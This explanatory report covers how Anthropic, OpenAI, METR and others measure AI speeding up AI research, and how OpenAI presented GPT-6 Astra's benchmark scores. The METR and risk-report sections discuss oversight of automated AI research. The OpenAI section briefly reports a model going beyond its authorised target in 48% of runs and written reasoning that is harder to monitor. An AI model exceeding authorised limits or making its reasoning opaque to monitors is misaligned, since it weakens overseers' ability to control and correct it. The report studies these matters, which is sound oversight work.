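The review was also slow compared with the development of new models. METR spent seven weeks on it before sending Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had developed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The review's conclusions cover Opus 4.6 and less capable models but explicitly exclude Mythos Preview.

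METR had a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could indicate where it had done so, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a right that METR wants to drop from future arrangements.

A veto generally makes published reviews harder to trust, because readers might never see the most critical ones. Here, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish its judgment that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Much of the criticism was possible only because Anthropic had published the initial split of answers in its system card and shown METR the survey questions.

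METR published two versions of its review. The original addresses the Risk Report as METR received it. The updated version accounts for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make: one respondent had never directly answered, and the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the harness, a word the Risk Report had left out. With those corrections, METR dropped one significant and one minor objection. It kept its objections to the range of answers, the reliability of staff judgement and the narrow focus on full automation.

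### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

By August 2026 Anthropic was judging its models partly by how much they sped up its research. Its policy now sets the relevant threshold at twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. In principle, this threshold addresses METR's broadest objection, because a company could reach it while people still chose what to work on.

According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. It therefore concluded that its models didn't meet the threshold for additional safeguards. But it had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in the February report.

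Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also saw signs that its models' ability to do research on their own was accelerating. The company also raised its estimate of a separate risk, that a misaligned model would cause serious harm, from "very low" to "low", but it attributed that change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Nobody at Anthropic can observe how fast the company would be moving in 2026 without AI, so a doubling of its speed is hard to measure, even though it sounds easier to measure than the ability to replace a person. METR had a smaller version of this problem when developers became reluctant to do experimental tasks without AI tools.

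One approach is to measure how quickly models improve. In February, Anthropic described doing this by estimating how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Suppose each new model has been equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing power and has taken six months to develop. If the next fourfold step takes three months, the pace has doubled. But Anthropic might have bought more chips or hired more people during that time, so it would still have to work out how much of the speedup came from AI.

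Individual researchers' speed isn't a good substitute either. Half of the February respondents thought they got at least twice as much done with Opus 4.6, but six months later, with stronger models, Anthropic didn't think its research as a whole was moving twice as fast. Both could be true. If 40% of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments and people do the other 60% twice as fast, the project takes 70% as long, so it moves about 1.4 times as fast. To finish in half the time, people would have to do their part six times as fast.

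The measures in the August report also give different estimates of how much better Anthropic's newest model is. The company compared its public models with Model 2, an internal model it doesn't plan to release. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. On AECI, a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for internal use, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

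Model 2 may be specialised for research. That would explain both results, and thezvi suspects something similar. If so, the general index could miss the kind of improvement most likely to speed up AI development. Mythos 5 had a lower substitution score than the earlier Mythos Preview, so a difference of a few points on that measure may not mean much.

Keeping Model 2 inside the company also removes one of METR's main reasons for agreeing about Opus 4.6, which was that the public had used the model for months. Outsiders have to rely much more on what Anthropic discloses about a model it never releases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't and would like it to next time.

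The more detailed wording of the thresholds also leaves room for interpretation. thezvi finds the new definition for automated research harder to parse but acceptable. He expects Anthropic to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. That would be sensible if Anthropic's judgement is good, but the company originally set thresholds in advance so that its decisions would depend less on its judgement at the time.

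## How much AI research AI does: company figures and outside tests

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of research speed, which no public benchmark measures. A near-perfect score on a coding test doesn't show whether the model's developer now builds new models faster. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, concedes this and offers internal company data instead.

The essay claims that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that a large gap remains in choosing goals. Most of the company's figures are about carrying out work, and only one tests research judgement directly.

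### Counting code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the rest includes code that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the leaders' estimate, though the article gives both figures.

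Claude's share of the lines of code doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer can spend a day deciding what a program should do, check the result, and contribute none of its lines. Claude's share can also rise without people writing any less. Anthropic's engineers each merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, so if Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Some of that 20% is automatically generated, so people probably aren't typing more than before, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

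Anthropic's second figure, the eightfold increase, compares lines of code merged per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the level in 2024. Output per person had been flat since 2021. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. The essay attributes the increase to "the typical engineer", but METR's Thomas Kwa points out that the figure is an average over all contributors, so a few very prolific people could account for much of the increase.

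Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to this for four years, so the benefit is the value of having fewer errors, which may be much less than four years of salary.

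### What staff estimate and what Claude judges

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so extra work like the 800 fixes shouldn't have inflated the answers.

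Respondents still had to imagine doing their jobs without AI, so they could easily have misjudged the difference, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Surveying 130 people instead of the 16 in the Opus 4.6 survey doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Anthropic cites METR's research and expects that the true figure was somewhat below four.

Anthropic measures success on real tasks by having a Claude model review Claude Code sessions. The model counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

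"Open-ended" here means that the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. Such a task can still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days of work. Finding the flag was hard, but confirming it only required changing the setting and seeing whether the jobs still crashed. A high success rate on problems like this is weak evidence about the ability to choose a research question, because there is no comparable test of whether the choice was right.

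The success rate can also rise for reasons other than a better model. Anthropic warns that shifts in people's workloads can change the rate in the short term. Engineers may learn which problems Claude handles well and give it more of those. The judge may also pass a session because the user missed a mistake and didn't correct it.

Anthropic's closest measure of research judgement tests how well Claude models choose the next step. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, all from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems. It showed each model only the work up to that moment and had it propose what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

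Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so, as it acknowledges, a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researcher. In a footnote, it reports that the models won only about 20% of the time when it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, a model that won on 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong decisions would win about 24% of the time overall. Detours would have to make up over two-thirds of all decisions for the model to win more than half.

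The judge's hindsight probably affects both results, since a suggestion looks better beside a choice known to have wasted time than beside one that worked. The improvement between models is more informative because both were tested on the same moments. Thirteen points is about 17 extra wins out of 129, a little over twice the standard error if the two models' results are treated as independent samples. That is decent evidence of progress, to the extent that a Claude judge can recognise a good research decision.

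### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also includes measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The estimate comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

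- At AL0, AI isn't involved.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

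In ordinary speech, the person who leads a research project usually decides its purpose. At AL4, a person still does that by writing the prompt. News coverage made the claim sound a little stronger. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary writes that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. According to Mint, the 90% includes the 26%, so roughly two-thirds of the work is at the collaborative level.

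Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The records may also overrepresent agents' work, which tends to leave a long written trail, because the thinking a person does before writing a prompt may not be recorded.

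The index also depends on how it counts new work. Suppose people lead all 100 of a team's tasks, and Claude then leads 35 small extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. If every task counts equally, Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although the original 100 are done exactly as before. The index would also be 26% if Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100 tasks and freed people for harder problems.

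Even a perfectly accurate index would measure how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the research moves. AI's share of the work can rise because the models improve or because staff get used to supervising them less closely.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, a post from early September. It said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities, so the claim is roughly comparable to Anthropic's AL4.

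Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, fewer than 30 of those successes would have come without help. Human interns also need help, so this doesn't make the name "intern" wrong, but the system's value depends on whether the help is a one-line hint or an afternoon spent repairing a failed experiment.

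OpenAI had made a more specific claim in July, when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. It said the model had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. (Post-training is the later stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.) Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Documenting it could have shown readers which parts of the job the model did and how OpenAI estimated the time saved.

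The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the companies' charts. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Scores could stay flat while engineering gets much faster, if models fail the tasks at some other step. Naam also used Claude to convert Anthropic's general ability score for Mythos Preview to the scale of public scores, which made the model's jump look smaller. The conversion may contain errors, because his point for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public score, though most of the others do.

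### From eight times the code to two or three times the research

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about researchers' total output. He presents the result as his own opinion and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

His simplest model is a standard formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

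Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with code. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula fixes how easily code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and designing experiments. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, in which the ease of substitution is a number σ (the elasticity of substitution) that can vary. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work.

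| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Multiplier on research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because Kwa starts from the amount of code people actually produced. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to other research, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel when the increase in code is near e², or about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold increase here.

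The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa keeps at 0.5 for simplicity. The simple model gives a multiplier of exactly 2 if coding took up a third of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took up 70%. He says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

The other big assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the multiplier falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough central value, reduces it to about 4.4-fold and lowers the multiplier to around 2.

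Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier.

Kwa gives more weight to the possibility that some of the code is barely useful. People at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other. Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimates the multiplier at about 2.5 and thinks it is probably above 2.

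His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and only about half of it has much value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's simple model would then give a multiplier of about 1.6. Neither can settle the matter from outside Anthropic, because they would need to know what the company's code does, how wordy it is, and how its researchers spend their days.

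Because experiments also need computing power, the company's research speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55. A multiplier of 2.5 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a multiplier of about 3.5. The 1.7 figure fits Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of doubling its pace. The staff survey fits less well, since a true fourfold increase in output would make research about 2.1 times as fast, but much depends on how far respondents overestimated their output.

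Kwa doesn't find the low result reassuring. By this formula, a company could more than triple the effective speed of its researchers before reaching the twofold mark. Computing power also roughly triples every year, which speeds up research but doesn't count towards the threshold.

### Questions whose answers weren't online

None of these figures measures whether AI can answer a research question well. Kirgis and colleagues tested that with what they call shadow evaluations. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

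They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set in training. The other was about raising an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credit for computing.

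The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both sets of authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong mainly in how they responded to disappointing results. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when those tests failed, and settled for weaker ones. The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. The agent on the alarm question tried several signals without success, then concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called that inference "a huge leap". The agent had dropped its initial ideas within 14 hours and never changed its approach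 in the remaining 110 hours.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but more feedback didn't help. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

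Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about concluding that AI can already judge research better than it can do it, and that developers could use such a judge as a training reward. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

To check whether Opus 4.8 or its harness was to blame, they gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial ones. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It also failed to make a new contribution.

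The study is small, and its judges were coauthors who had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The low scores are probably still right, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. But nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the study can't show how far the agents fell short of a person with equal time. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's best model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

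The team's forecasts suggest that the result was uncertain in advance. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

Anthropic's essay describes a far more successful research project, in which its agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, reaching 65% would close a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of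 computing.

These agents also proposed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, they received a score after every attempt and could see whether they were getting closer, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Anthropic acknowledges both points and says the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The contrast fits Greenblatt's view that AI does far better when it can check its own work.

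The main disagreement is about which kind of work limits AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up the field a great deal while people choose the directions. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be what limits progress. But their agents failed because they didn't choose a fair test or notice when a plan wasn't working, and researchers need those skills for incremental work too, at least when they have no score to measure their progress.

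### METR's look inside Anthropic

Outsiders could answer more of these questions if they saw the companies' own records. METR got unusually extensive access to Anthropic's records in autumn 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had concluded in August that they hadn't.

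Readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

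Full disclosure might not have settled the question either. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

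## GPT-6 Astra: how a launch reported its scores

Most of what METR saw inside Anthropic is still confidential, but anyone can check the claims in a launch post. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a post containing 40 rows of scores and 17 footnotes. It opens the post by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The evidence for the later claims ranges from an outside organisation's measurements to a customer's praise.

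### Claims with scores and claims without

| Evidence | Abilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An outside organisation's score | Learning unfamiliar games, general ability, working as a coding agent | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| A score on a public test, mostly run by OpenAI | Computer use, browsing, mathematics, science, most of the coding, exploiting security flaws | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| A score on OpenAI's own test | Staying within set limits, describing its own abilities accurately, design, database work | 0% of runs went beyond the authorised target, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
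| Examples, customer quotations or adjectives | Writing, slides, knowing when to ask a question, keeping track of a changing request | Slides that are "well laid out" |

Some outside scores do not fit OpenAI's headline claims well. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but it scored 67.0 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 5 (68.1) and Claude Fable 5 (67.2). On Artificial Analysis' general index, it scored 61.2, behind three Anthropic models, the best of which scored 65.7. OpenAI included all of these scores in its own tables. Astra led on other coding tests, so whether it is the best depends on which tests matter to the reader.

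Fable 5 and Astra nearly tied on FrontierCode, the benchmark built around what maintainers would accept, scoring 64.9% and 64.5% on the longer version. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary changes, ending with a statement that the goal was "clean, mergeable code". In a footnote, OpenAI quotes the instruction, compares it to one Astra gets in OpenAI's coding product, and says that nobody tuned it for the test. OpenAI mentions no such instruction for the other models.

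The claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world rests on OpenAI's own tests. Only one of the six alignment rows in the results table includes another company's models. That row is a test of computer use, in which Astra scored 2.4% and the best Anthropic model scored 9.5% (lower is better). OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which counts against Astra.

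Other footnotes change what a row means. On a test of recent browser vulnerabilities, the table gives Astra 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. According to the footnote, Sol's score was low because of a limit on the number of turns. When fewer runs hit limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which makes Astra's score about 3.4 times as high. Every score is the best that a model reached at any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting.

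None of the 40 rows measures how well Astra writes, and there is no GDPval score. For legal work, OpenAI quotes an executive at Harvey, a customer, who compares Astra to a discerning lawyer. OpenAI also claims that Astra has become better at deciding when to ask about an unclear instruction, which matters a great deal in an office. It supports this claim with demonstrations.

According to Engadget, Anthropic's reporting was similarly uneven when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, with a figure for respecting boundaries but none for clearer writing.

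### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try things, work out what each action does, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public beforehand and found that people can solve every game.

A full score requires completing the games efficiently. The foundation set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model that needs more actions is less efficient. An average person would therefore score below 100%. OpenAI's July post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. One likely reason is that the baseline excludes players who never finished a level.

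ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, which use the same games but differ in what the model can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long, which OpenAI calls "compaction".

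Suppose that on its fifth move a model reasons at length and concludes that a button lengthens one arm of a machine and shortens another. With the Standard harness, that reasoning is gone by the sixth move, so the model has to work out the rule again unless it wrote it down. With the Provider Adapter, the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Astra was unusually good at writing such notes. It invented a shorthand in which `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` recorded planned changes to two moving parts. It still did far better when it didn't have to rely on notes. The table shows its scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, with the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000.

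| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

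With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort makes little difference to Astra's score. The model scored 96.7% with no reasoning, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. Much of the extra reasoning with the Standard harness probably goes into rediscovering what the model had already worked out. That would also explain why, on games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter.

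OpenAI used the 99.9% in its opening paragraph and again in its table, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't mention the 62.7%, or that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that 99.9% and 7.8% are results from different tests, and that The Next Web's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without saying so. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in one generation, so it is odd that OpenAI chose the less valid comparison.

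### Which harness is fairer

OpenAI had made its case for the second harness in July, before Astra. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that it trains its models and deploys them in its products with both features, so the official harness tested them under conditions customers don't encounter.

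This is a strong argument if the question is how useful Astra is. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the 500 testers didn't have to rely on written notes.

ARC Prize supports the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A model that understands a game should know which facts to write down.

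The Provider Adapter makes comparisons between companies harder, because a rival's model may also do much better with a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is the vendor's own figure, and it may not be comparable with ARC Prize's measurement because the games may have been different. If the figure is accurate and comparable, most of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table comes from their harnesses.

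ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, labelled separately. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games. But Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation calls this a major milestone, but warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world because they have fixed rules and definite goals.

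### Partial credit for computer tasks

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI labels the row "partial score" in the table but omits the label from the paragraph that announces the result.

With partial credit, a model earns some points for a task it leaves unfinished. An average of 72.6% could mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks and earned nothing for the rest, or that it did about three quarters of every task and finished none. Astra completed at most 72.6% of the tasks, but readers can't work out the exact share from the average.

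OpenAI does not report what share of tasks were completed in full. Partial credit shows progress that pass-or-fail grading can hide, but the completion rate is more useful to someone who wants to delegate a job without supervising it. Ranking the models by completion rate might also change their order, since Claude Opus 5 was only 2.4 points behind Astra on the partial-credit score.

The 72.6% also comes from an offline subset of OSWorld 2.0. Much of the computer work OpenAI describes in the post, such as online research and web forms, needs an internet connection.

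### Mathematics without an answer key

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 97.6% on it, compared with 83.0% for Sol, so the test is now saturated. Such benchmarks use problems with known answers, and one way to make a harder test is to use unsolved problems instead.

OpenAI had begun to do this before the launch. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000. Scientific American later reported that a key step in one result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that mathematicians found the step less novel than it had first seemed.

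The August announcement also omitted the number of failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems. Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest a far more reliable model than ten in 10,000. eWeek called for testing on a list of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted.

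Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a benchmark of 68 problems from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered both important and difficult. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access.

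The model must submit its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone first states the problem precisely in Lean. The model then writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted results. A single invalid step makes the whole proof fail. Because the kernel does the checking, no human has to follow the argument.

The result still depends on whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. Suppose a problem asks whether every positive whole number has some property, and the Lean version includes zero by mistake. A model could "disprove" the conjecture by showing that zero lacks the property, and the kernel would accept the proof. Fifty of Epoch's statements came from an existing library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch produced the other 18 with AI, and Bloom checked that they matched the original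 problems.

Astra solved two of the 68, for a score of 3%. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, working for about 15 hours on each. Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. These attempts, which don't count toward the score, brought the total solved to five problems and cost over $220,000. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on those five problems and failed in all 172 attempts on the others. Repeating an attempt helped with a few problems the model was able to solve and seems to have made no difference on the rest, at least at these budgets.

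Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. An earlier OpenAI model had solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a solution but run out of money before formalising it. Epoch concludes that AI breakthroughs of this kind are "real but still fairly uncommon".

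### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a different model, which it hasn't released or named. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded this kind of testing because the model had saturated the company's existing mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. On average, a result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service.

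The manuscripts belong to 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If each family settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that these were the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems too. Some of the published proofs may also turn out to be wrong, which would lower the rate.

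Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's manuscripts. These results aren't directly comparable with the two Astra solved, because OpenAI's model had no $300 limit and didn't have to write every proof in Lean.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Mathematicians have to read the proofs of the rest. Errors came to light within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions.

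Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but withdrawals reflect only the errors found so far. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, compared with 42% of the whole collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version.

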